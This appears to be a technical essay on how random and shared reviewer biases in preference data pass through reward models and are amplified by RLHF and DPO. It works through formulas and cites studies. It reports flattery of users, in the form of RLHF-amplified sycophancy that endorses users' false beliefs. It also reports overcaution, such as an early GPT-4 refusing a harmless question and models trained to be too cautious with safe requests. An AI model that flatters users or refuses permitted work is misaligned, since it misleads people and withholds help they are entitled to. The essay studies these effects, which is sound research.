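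Real reviewers show preferences of about this strength. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed 30,847 judgments from the MultiPref dataset. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, reviewers preferred the longer one about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). They preferred answers with Markdown formatting over answers without it almost as often. Some of this may be deserved, since a longer answer can be better.

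The table compares the two kinds of error when B has the attribute. The percentages are the share of labels that favour A.

| True lead of A | No errors | 20% of labels flipped at random | Lean of $\theta = 1$ towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 88% |

The shared bias puts the worse answer ahead whenever A's true lead is below 1, which random flips never do. When the lead is 2, both errors give A 73% of the votes, so it is impossible to tell from that pair alone which error occurred. When the lead is 3, the bias distorts the votes less than the flips do. A shared bias therefore matters most between answers of similar quality, where a small bonus for the attribute decides the winner.

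In the original explanation, only *some* reviewers cause the chatbot's bias. Suppose that a fifth of the reviewers lean towards the attribute with strength 2 and the rest are neutral. On otherwise equal pairs, the answer with the attribute wins 58% of the time. The neutral majority weakens the bias, but the reward model still learns a bonus of about 0.3 for the attribute.

Having reviewers work independently does little to remove a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that independent influences on reviewers average out only if they are also centred on the right judgement. If most influences push the same way, the average judgement shifts in that direction, even if no reviewer affects another. If reviewers' errors are also correlated, the dataset contains fewer independent judgements than labels, so its estimates are less precise than its size suggests.

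### Harsh reviewers and opposing leans

A reviewer who is equally harsh on every answer does no harm in pairwise comparisons. If the reviewer privately takes $h$ points off both answers, the difference is

$$\big(r(x,A) - h\big) - \big(r(x,B) - h\big) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

and the choice stays the same. The cancellation fails if the reviewer is harsh only on answers with a certain attribute, such as refusals. It also fails if a developer builds pairs from separate scores by different reviewers, because an answer can then lose only because it got the stricter one.

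Harshness matters more when a model learns directly from scores, as a simulation in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) shows. The researchers trained models to predict people's ratings from the scores of several AI judges, and corrupted some of the human ratings. When 30% of the ratings varied randomly by 3 points, the models still explained more than half of the variation in people's preferences. Raters who consistently scored up to 2 points too high or too low, or who used only part of the scale, reduced that share more. At 50% contamination, the models explained less than 40% of the variation.

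Reviewers can also have opposite biases. If half of them favour an attribute with strength 1 and the other half disfavour it equally, two answers that differ only in that attribute each win half the time, and the reward model learns no bonus for it. When the answers also differ in quality, the opposing biases act much like random error, so an answer that should win 88% of the time wins 84%.

When reviewers lean in opposite directions with unequal strength, their pooled votes can show less bias than their average lean suggests. Suppose two thirds of reviewers favour an attribute with strength 2 and one third disfavour it with strength 1. The average lean is 1, which corresponds to choosing the answer with the attribute in 73% of otherwise equal pairs. But the majority chooses that answer 88% of the time and the minority 27%, which averages to 68%, or log-odds of 0.74. Very strong leans affect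 the average vote less than their size suggests because no reviewer can choose an answer more than 100% of the time.

Ferrara and colleagues saw opposing leans partly cancel in a simulation with 60 artificial reviewers, 20 of whom leaned against the others. The average lean was 1.13, but on pairs that differed only in the attribute, the votes had log-odds of 0.70. A developer cannot rely on this cancellation, because it depends on who rates what. If one group supplies most of the labels on a topic, those labels will still reflect its lean, even when the whole team is balanced.

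### Experiments with flipped labels

In the best-known test of random errors, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They concluded that accuracy held until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. The models' confidence fell much earlier, as their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. This matches the formula, since flips shrink the gaps without reversing them.

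The paper's results are less reassuring than its conclusion. With 30% of labels flipped, most of the models kept 90–95% of their best accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data kept only 79%. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so if that model's best had been 70%, it would have dropped to about 55%, close to chance. The data also contained errors before the flips. If 16% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 30% at random brought the share of wrong labels to about 36%.

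The flips narrowed the gap between the models' predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error, which measures this gap, from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment on the Helpful-Harmless data and measured the gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were wrong for one with 2 billion. By the formula, it should halve at 25% for nearly even pairs and at a lower percentage for lopsided ones, so the smaller model is in line with the formula and the larger one was somewhat more robust than expected. Accuracy barely reflected the damage, falling by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller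 model when 10% of labels were flipped.

A developer who watches only accuracy can therefore miss many wrong labels. Wu describes a bug in the scores of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after the dataset's release. Asking reviewers to justify their choices might not expose such errors either. In 200 trials with 50 participants, Wu secretly swapped in the answer the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants did not object in 91% of the trials.

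Random errors in the ratings might also strengthen a bias that the reviewers did not add. In Wu's results, the smaller model's scores already rose slightly with answer length (a correlation of 0.16). When Wu flipped 30% of the labels at random, the correlation rose to 0.29. Even when Wu flipped half the labels, which leaves no information about what people prefer, longer answers still tended to score higher, although the differences between scores were tiny. The flips were unrelated to length, so the model probably relied more on this simple cue as the evidence for better ones weakened.

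The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward model lost almost all useful information, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left much of it intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing more to what the model learns. Real reviewers probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so experiments that spread errors evenly may underestimate the harm.

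To test whether this affects the answers users would get, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. Wu then scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the selected answers improved on a random choice, and with 50% flipped they were no better than random. Yet every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores when there were more answers to choose from. Because the evaluation used a reward model, it shows how much the corrupted models diverged from that model, but doesn't directly show how much worse people would find the answers.

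*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports the prediction that more data can make up for random errors. Of its 300,000 labels, drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% favoured the answer with the lower true score. Results improved along the same mathematical curve as with perfect labels, although the paper's theory predicts this only with more comparisons, and the fit was slightly looser. The errors fell mostly on pairs with similar true scores, as the Bradley–Terry model implies, and were unrelated to any attribute.

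### Errors that follow a pattern

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the derivation for shared bias. The researchers used HelpSteer2, where reviewers also rate how much better an answer is, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They corrupted the labels in two ways, trained reward models on them, and tested the models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. With "systematic shift noise" in every label, average accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without it. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to absorb systematic biases.

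But the shift moved each label one level up or down with equal probability, regardless of what the answers contained, so it did not systematically favour any attribute. The moves largely cancel across many labels. A single step also cannot reverse a preference, because a label of +1 becomes either +2 or a tie. The experiment shows that the method tolerates imprecise judgements of *how much* better an answer is, but it does not test the effect of reviewers who favour a particular attribute.

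Replacing half the labels with random levels reversed only about 21% of the preferences, because only three of the seven levels contradict a given preference. Accuracy fell to 75.7% in that case, and to 53.2%, close to guessing, when the researchers replaced every label.

A real test has to tie the errors to an attribute. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) did this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the Helpful-Harmless data. It flipped labels either at random or by length, the latter to create a preference for shorter answers. The table shows how often the DPO model's implied scores agreed with the test labels.

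| Labels flipped | At random | According to length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels according to length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The exact figures are uncertain, since accuracy does not fall steadily as more labels are flipped. The test may also exaggerate the difference. Wu's results suggest that the original labels slightly favour longer answers, which gives a model that has learned to prefer shorter ones another reason to disagree with them. Still, the same error rate can clearly have very different effects.

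Cho and colleagues also tested Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed to withstand wrong labels. It did better than ordinary DPO at every rate of random flips. But when 20% or more of the labels were flipped according to length, it did worse than both ordinary DPO and guessing. A defence against random error can therefore make results worse when the errors share a bias.

### What the votes cannot reveal

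If a developer knows which reviewer gave each label, it seems possible to estimate everyone's bias and subtract it. Ferrara and colleagues proved that this works only in part. In their model, each reviewer $k$ has a separate lean $\theta_k$, and the log-odds that this reviewer prefers A to B are

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) + \theta_k\,\big(a(x,A) - a(x,B)\big)$$

Now raise the score of every answer that has the attribute by some number $c$, and lower every reviewer's lean by the same $c$. The log-odds become

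$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) + c\,\big(a(x,A)-a(x,B)\big) + (\theta_k - c)\,\big(a(x,A)-a(x,B)\big)$$

The two terms with $c$ cancel, so the probability of every vote stays exactly the same. The votes therefore cannot determine $c$.

Suppose three reviewers compare many pairs that differ only in the attribute, and their votes imply that they value it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. The attribute may be worth nothing, in which case all three are biased towards it. It may be worth 1 point, in which case the first reviewer undervalues it, the second is right and the third overvalues it. Or it may be worth 2 points, in which case all three are biased against it. These explanations fit the votes equally well, and in each of them the biases of the first and second reviewers differ by 0.5 points, as do those of the second and third.

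By the theorem, this is the only new ambiguity. The votes determine every difference between two reviewers' leans, but not the average lean. When two reviewers judge the same pair and only one answer has the attribute, any alternative explanation of their votes must change the gap between the two answers' scores by a single amount and shift both reviewers' leans by that amount to compensate. These reviewers also share pairs with others, so the same shift applies to everyone linked through shared pairs.

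This argument requires reviewers to label some of the same pairs. MultiPref has four reviewers for each pair, but Wu describes a single label per pair as the usual practice. Without any overlap, the theorem leaves a separate unknown for every reviewer, so even the differences between reviewers can't be determined. In practice, a reward model gives similar answers similar scores, which provides some indirect overlap, but the estimates then depend on how well the model does this.

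With enough overlap, the differences are quite easy to recover. In the simulation with 60 artificial reviewers, the estimated leans correlated with the true ones at 0.95 for one attribute and 0.98 for another. A correlation ignores any constant added to all the estimates, so these figures confirm only that the differences can be recovered from the votes, as expected from the theorem.

The chatbot's bias comes from preferences that the reviewers share, not from the differences between them. The language model is trained without information about which reviewer gave each label, so it cannot reproduce one reviewer's departure from the rest, but it can absorb a shared preference. Unfortunately, developers cannot tell from the votes how much of that preference is bias. Ferrara and colleagues found that ordinary DPO does absorb shared bias, and their method for removing it requires the developer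 to name the attribute involved first.

This limits every remedy that uses only the ratings. A developer can find reviewers who differ from their colleagues and give their ratings less weight, but can't tell from the ratings which side is biased. If the whole team shares a bias, nobody stands out. Collecting more ratings from the same team doesn't help, and neither does correcting for randomly flipped ratings.

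The missing information has to come from outside the ratings. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgements from reviewers known to be unbiased. Since $\theta_k$ is zero for these reviewers, their votes on pairs that differ only in the attribute would show the attribute's true value. But a developer needs other evidence that the reviewers are unbiased, because their votes cannot prove it.

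Written guidelines can supply such evidence when they are specific enough. OpenAI's fossil-fuel rule requires the argument to be given "without qualifiers", so any preference for an added warning about climate change is an error, even if every reviewer shares it. A rule that only requires answers to be helpful does not determine how much of the 73% preference for longer answers is bias.

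## How a bias in the reward grows in the fine-tuned model

A bias in the reward model's scores reaches users only after the developer trains the language model to get high scores. This training can turn a moderate preference among reviewers into something the chatbot does almost every time.

### The amplification formula

Under a KL penalty, the ideal fine-tuned model weights each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. When reviewers share a lean of strength $\theta$ towards an attribute, the score includes the bonus $\theta\,a(x,y)$, so the solution becomes

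$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\theta\,a(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Without the last factor, this is the model that unbiased reviewers would have produced. The last factor equals $\exp(\theta/\beta)$ for every answer with the attribute and 1 for every other answer. Adding up the probabilities of the two groups therefore gives

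$$\text{odds of the attribute} = e^{\theta/\beta}\times\text{odds after unbiased training}$$

If the true scores follow the same distribution with and without the attribute, unbiased training leaves the attribute as common as it was in the reference model. Suppose the distributions are the same and $\theta=1$, so reviewers choose the answer with the attribute in 73% of otherwise equal pairs. The table shows how often the ideal fine-tuned model then uses the attribute.

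| $\beta$ | Reference model uses it 50% of the time | 10% of the time | 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 15% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 99.6% |

If the model used the attribute half the time before fine-tuning, then with $\beta=1$ the fine-tuned model uses it as often as reviewers chose it. A larger $\beta$ makes the model's preference weaker than the reviewers', and a smaller $\beta$ makes it stronger. Researchers often use values below 1. For example, Gao and colleagues trained with $\beta=0.5$, and Ferrara and colleagues with $\beta=0.1$.

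The bias grows because reviewers choose between answers, while training maximises a score. Reviewers with a bias of 1 towards an attribute still pick the answer without it 27% of the time. A model trained to maximise reward gains a point whenever it uses the attribute, so its best policy is to use it in nearly every answer, unless the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

Training also amplifies small biases. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the reviewers lean towards an attribute with strength 2 and the rest are neutral, answers with the attribute win 58% of otherwise equal pairs. If the starting model uses the attribute half the time, the ideal model uses it 65% of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and 96% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that training could amplify the effect of strained reviewers in the same way. In their hypothetical case, strain raises the preference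 for a validating answer from 50% to 53%, which the formula turns into 77% at $\beta=0.1$.

Random errors leave the better answer with the higher reward, so the same amplification helps here. In the earlier example, flips cut the better answer's share of the labels from 80% to 68%. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the ideal model at $\beta=0.5$ gives the better answer 82% of the time instead of 94%. At $\beta=0.1$, it gives the better answer more than 99.9% of the time with or without the flips.

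Random errors can create a bias by chance when there are few labels. Suppose unbiased reviewers choose at random between answers that differ only in one attribute. After 100 such pairs, the reward model's estimate of the attribute's value has a standard error of 0.2. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of that size in the attribute's favor raises the share of the fine-tuned model's answers with the attribute from 50% to 88%. After 10,000 pairs, an error of one standard error raises it only to 55%. Chance biases are therefore a greater concern on topics that few reviewers rated.

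Repeated training can compound a bias if each fine-tuned model becomes the next reference model. With $\theta=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a second round with equally biased reviewers raises the share of answers with the attribute from 88% to 98%. The bias also becomes harder to correct, because the reward model can learn the attribute's value only from pairs in which one answer has it and the other doesn't. When 98% of answers have the attribute, fewer than 4% of random pairs are of this kind.

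These figures describe the exact solution, which real training does not reach. Developers train for a limited number of steps, and each step changes parameters that affect many answers at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies the training process, using a formal framework to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

### Which behaviours increase

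The formula assumes a fixed bonus, but many behaviours earn a higher score on some prompts and a lower one on others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the general condition for a behaviour to increase and apply it to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Their $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, the inverse of the $\beta$ used here, so the formulas below replace it with $1/\beta$.

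Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The change in the behaviour's frequency on prompt $x$, from the reference model to the ideal fine-tuned model, is

$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left(g(x,y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right)$$

The covariance is positive if, among the reference model's answers, those with the behaviour have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than those without it. The behaviour then becomes more common. Otherwise, it stays equally common or becomes rarer. The behaviour can become more common even if nobody deliberately rewards it, because it increases whenever it tends to occur in answers that score well for other reasons.

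If the reference model shows the behaviour with probability $p$, the same expression equals

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ with and without the behaviour. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference model almost always corrects a false belief. A model that is sure of its facts therefore has some protection, although the last column of the table above shows that strong optimisation can overcome it.

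Under weak optimisation, meaning a large $\beta$, the change is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,r)/\beta$. Only average scores matter in this case, so sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose, in an example based on one of Shapira and colleagues' constructions, that half the reference model's answers agree with the user and all of these score 1. Among the correcting answers, 90% score 0 and 10% are excellent and score 3, for an average of 0.3. At $\beta=2$, agreement rises from 50% to 55%. At $\beta=0.5$, it falls to 15%, because most answers are then excellent corrections. A test at one strength of optimisation therefore may not predict even whether agreement will rise or fall at another.

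### The link to reviewers

To connect the scores to the people who gave the ratings, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer $y_1$ agrees with the false belief and the other, $y_0$, corrects it. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that reviewers prefer the agreeing answer:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)}\right]$$

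If the Bradley–Terry model describes the reviewers perfectly and the reward model has unlimited data, $B(x)$ equals the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. A positive $B(x)$ then means that weak optimisation increases sycophancy on that prompt. If the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, that conclusion is certain only if $B(x)$ exceeds a margin that depends on the size of the misfit. When the two groups of answers are equally good and reviewers share a fixed lean, $B$ equals $\theta$.

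Agreeing answers can win most of the votes even when $B$ is negative. Suppose reviewers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because agreeing would be dangerous. The agreeing answers win 54% of all votes, yet $B$ is about −0.09, because the strong preference against agreeing in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preference for it in the other nine. Weak optimisation would slightly reduce sycophancy in this case.

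The statistic measures a lean towards whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for users on both sides of a dispute. Collecting equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing prompts does not remove this bias, and may produce a chatbot that agrees with everyone. Because sycophantic answers change with the user's beliefs, sycophancy does not easily explain a chatbot that gives every user the same one-sided answer.

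Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why reviewers might favour agreement. A reviewer who knows that the user is wrong may still find an agreeing answer kinder, or the reviewer may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, models should become more sycophantic when reviewers rate answers to their own prompts than when they rate answers to other people's prompts. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

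### How often reward models favour agreement

They did test how often reward models favour agreement. They took questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored the answers. These reward models had roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

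The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, which is often enough to matter, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot.

It is less certain that reviewers caused the tilt. Shapira and colleagues measured the scores of reward models, not the votes behind them, and a small reward model may score the wrong answer to a trivia question higher because it cannot identify the right one. The two sets of instructions may also have produced responses in different styles. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models might give higher scores to an encouraging or assertive tone, and they did not control for length. Also, not every belief was clearly false. For example, one prompt asks for the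 chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

Their second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. It used best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger $N$ has a similar effect to a smaller $\beta$, but no training takes place. The change in a behaviour's frequency is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left(g(x,y),\,U(x,y)^{N-1}\right)$$

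where $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than $y$. On prompts where the scores had favoured agreement, sycophancy rose as $N$ grew. On prompts where they had favoured correction, it fell.

The result is less surprising because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the bias was measured on scripted answers from one model, and it predicted what happened to ordinary answers from another, so it is not just an artefact of the scripts.

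Shapira and colleagues also compared a publicly available 8-billion-parameter model before and after RLHF, and found more sycophancy afterwards. This is evidence from real training, but from only one pair of models. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so a simple count of prompts would not lead us to expect this increase. The prompts where the reward favoured sycophancy may have had larger reward gaps, or the reward model used in that training may have had different preferences.

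### Planted biases in simulated reviewers

Ferrara and colleagues planted a known bias in the reviewers so that they could trace it to the fine-tuned model. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and signed many of the answers with invented names. The first names came from published lists and signalled gender (woman or man) and race (white or black). Four of the 60 simulated reviewers described earlier then voted on each pair, based partly on the answers' quality and partly on the planted bias towards women's names and black-coded names. The experiment tracks how a text marker spreads through training and does not measure human prejudice.

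When two answers differed only in the name, an answer with a woman-coded name received about 72% of the votes, and one with a black-coded name about 67%. Ferrara and colleagues trained three models on the votes with ordinary DPO at $\beta=0.1$, then had each one answer 300 new prompts and sign each answer with any name. The table gives the probability of each kind of name.

| Model | Woman-coded, before | Woman-coded, after | Black-coded, before | Black-coded, after |
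|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | 96.4% | 51.7% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.5% | 96.7% | 52.1% | 98.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 46.6% | 98.8% | 50.3% | 99.5% |

When one side got only about 30% of the votes, the fine-tuned models almost never chose it. The reference models started close to balanced, so all of the growth in the bias came from the preference training.

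The formula for the ideal solution predicts the direction of the change well but overstates its size, as real training stops far short of that solution. For the smallest model, it predicts that the odds of a woman-coded name should rise about 13,000-fold and those of a black-coded name about 1,100-fold. The actual increases were 27-fold and about 100-fold. The formula also does not explain why the attribute with the weaker lean moved further in all three models. Many of the black-coded names begin with the same word fragment, such as "La" or "De", so training may have promoted them together.

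An automatic judge that saw the answers without their signatures scored them higher after training than before, so the models improved in other respects while they learned the bias. A developer who tracked only overall quality would have missed the bias and considered the training a success.

The planted votes followed the Bradley–Terry model with an added bias, as the theory assumes. The experiment therefore confirms that DPO learns this kind of bias, but real reviewers may not vote this way.

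### Longer answers from real reviewers

Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on MultiPref, whose 227 real reviewers had preferred a much longer answer about 73% of the time. After ordinary DPO, the average length of answers to new prompts rose from 289 to 384 tokens (words or parts of words) for the smallest model, from 310 to 378 for Llama, and from 313 to 395 for Mistral.

Some of this may be an improvement, but a further test suggests that much of what the smallest model learned was about length. In a separate set of runs, Ferrara and colleagues checked how often the model's implied scores predicted the reviewers' choices on pairs held back from training. The scores were right 64% of the time when one answer was much longer, but only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, when the lengths were similar.

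The reviewers favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, yet the models hardly used it more after training. The smallest model's rate rose from 58% of answers to 62%, which is within the variation between runs, and Llama's rose from 56% to 57%. One possible reason is that the answers differed clearly in length in 59% of the judgments but in formatting in only 26%, so the training data contained fewer examples of the formatting preference. The models' implied scores still predicted reviewers' choices better when only one answer was formatted, which indicates that they had learned some of the preference. A bias in the ratings can therefore affect a model's scores without visibly changing its answers.

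### Random errors under the same kind of training

Gao and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment with errors that had no shared bias. They trained a large reward model on real preference data and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of answers, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, but corrupted a chosen share of the labels. They then trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and counted how often its new answers scored higher than its old ones. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

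When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the trained model's win rate against the original by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still won more than half the time, so training remained worthwhile. The win rate dropped below one half only at 50%.

This pattern fits the earlier formula for random flips, in which the better answer keeps 40% of its lead when 30% of labels are wrong, 10% when 45% are wrong, and none at 50%. Optimisation can turn even a small lead into a clear preference, so the win rate probably falls little until almost no lead remains. The theory in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) is consistent with this, giving a guarantee for DPO and related methods that depends on the noise rate and the distribution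 of the data.

Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of error and found that, at the same rate, they did similar harm. They concluded that the rate matters and the type does not. A reader could take this to mean that a shared bias in 20% of labels is no worse than 20% of random slips, but none of the three kinds involved a shared bias:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
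- Stochastic noise flips labels more often when the two answers have similar true scores.
- Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each answer's score before comparing them.

In all three, the errors are unrelated to length, tone, political slant or any other attribute, so they weaken the preference for better answers without creating a preference for anything else. Even if the Gaussian errors had a positive average, it would cancel out, as uniform harshness does. Gao and colleagues left out the short-sighted reviewer from *B-Pref*, a simulated reviewer with a consistent bias, because they considered it unrealistic for text. When Cho and colleagues tied the errors to length, the errors did more damage than random ones at the same rate.

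Gao and colleagues' measure of success would also have hidden some biases. Their "true" scores came from a reward model trained on human reviewers' ratings, so any bias the reviewers shared counted as quality.

Gao and colleagues tried using a larger $\beta$ to protect a model from bad labels and found that it generally did not help and sometimes made the summaries worse. The formula suggests a similar limit for shared bias. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the effects of the bias and of true quality by the same factor, so the model becomes less biased but also learns less.

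### Prompts that no reviewer rated

A bias can spread beyond the prompts that reviewers rated, because the reward model also scores answers to other prompts. DPO can spread it too, since it changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt.

Ferrara and colleagues measured both the names and the longer answers on prompts outside the training data, so their experiments show that a bias spreads at least to new prompts of a similar kind. The experiments show less about whether it spreads to different behaviour. For example, a model that has learned to sign with women's names might also recommend women for jobs. The researchers wrote 100 prompts that ask for a choice between two equally qualified candidates, but did not include the results in their tables.

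Research on beneficial traits suggests that a rewarded trait can spread beyond the domains used in training. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI rewarded a model for such traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and kept the gains under adversarial pressure. Training reinforces a trait that reviewers happened to favour in the same way as one the developer chose deliberately, so an unintended trait could plausibly spread too if the reward favoured it as consistently.

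How far a trait spreads seems to depend on the model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment on openly available models, using their own training data because OpenAI had not published the details of its data. On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained traits, including truthfulness, also improved in domains left out of training. The effects were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

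A preference can pass from one model to another through ratings of unrelated text, although researchers have so far shown this only between closely related models. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave an AI judge a favourite animal and had it score lists of made-up words or numbers that a small language model wrote. The lists never named the animal, but the small model's preference still moved towards it in 18 of 48 versions of the experiment. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the difference between the scores of judges with different favourites. The shifts were small. In the example Kim and Choi give, the relative probability of two animals' names changed by about 7%.

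They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family of models, apparently because such a judge expressed the same preference through different lists. Human reviewers have even less in common with the model's internal workings, so their biases should spread mainly through attributes the model can pick up from the answers they rated, such as length, tone or agreement with the user.

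## Biases that arise when reviewers follow the guidelines

A slight bias in the ratings can become a strong bias in the chatbot, but the chatbot can be biased even if every reviewer followed the guidelines closely. The bias could come from the guidelines themselves, from what the language model learned before anyone rated it, or from what the reward model learned from correct ratings.

### Vague guidelines

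OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the unwanted behaviour remaining after RLHF can arise when instructions to reviewers are "underspecified". The model might help with a crime or refuse harmless requests. An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, saying it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". A later version suggested discount and duty-free shops, and warned about smoking.

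A reviewer whose instructions ask for harmless answers, but do not mention legal products that damage health, could follow them carefully and prefer the refusal. However, OpenAI did not trace the cigarette answer to particular ratings. It wrote only that vague instructions can cause such behaviour, and did not estimate how often they do.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe an experiment in which reviewers ranked answers to users who had brought up self-harm. Some reviewers favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues give this as an example of reviewers falling back on "personal biases" when instructions leave a gap. The reviewers were evidently trying to help, and nothing in the account suggests that they broke a rule. But they shared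 a bias towards one attribute of an answer, so more ratings from the same people would only repeat it. Mu and colleagues do not report how many reviewers did this, or whether any model went on to give American numbers to users abroad.

They do report how human safety ratings affected a whole model. A model trained with these ratings scored 91.7 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, while a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. The human ratings had made the model too cautious with safe requests. The score was 97.1 when a language model applied detailed written rules instead, a remedy covered in a later section. This suggests that precise rules help, but the experiment changed both the precision of the rules and who applied them, so it does not show how much of the excess caution came from vague guidelines.

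Precise rules take a lot of writing. In a simplified example from Mu and colleagues, a reviewer grades refusals from 1 to 7. A short apology with a plain statement that the model cannot help gets a 7, each flaw, such as a judgemental tone, lowers the grade by a point, and any disallowed content lowers it to 1. An instruction like "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" leaves far more to the reviewer, who must first decide which topics are controversial.

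### Guidelines that ask for the wrong thing

A precise rule can also be a bad one. In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), language models judged chatbots' answers against the developers' published rules. Under a statement on imminent harm in OpenAI's Model Spec, the chatbot should acknowledge its lack of expertise and offer generic advice "without detailing what the advice should be used for". In one test, the judges marked every selected chatbot's answer as a violation because it explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could have prevented the harm.

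In this case, a reviewer who ignored the rule's wording would have given a better rating than one who obeyed it. Human reviewers, unlike the AI judges, might well have followed the rule's evident purpose. But if a developer then checked their ratings strictly against the wording, the checks would push the reviewers towards making the same mistake as the AI judges.

Some rules require reviewers to make politically disputed judgements. The rules for Sparrow, an earlier Google chatbot, covered microaggressions and conspiracy theories. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Sparrow's developers based the first rule on academic work about harmful language and the second on Wikipedia's page about conspiracy theories. These are reasonable sources for a definition, but people disagree about what counts as a microaggression, so a reviewer who applies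 the rule faithfully passes on the view of whoever defined the term.

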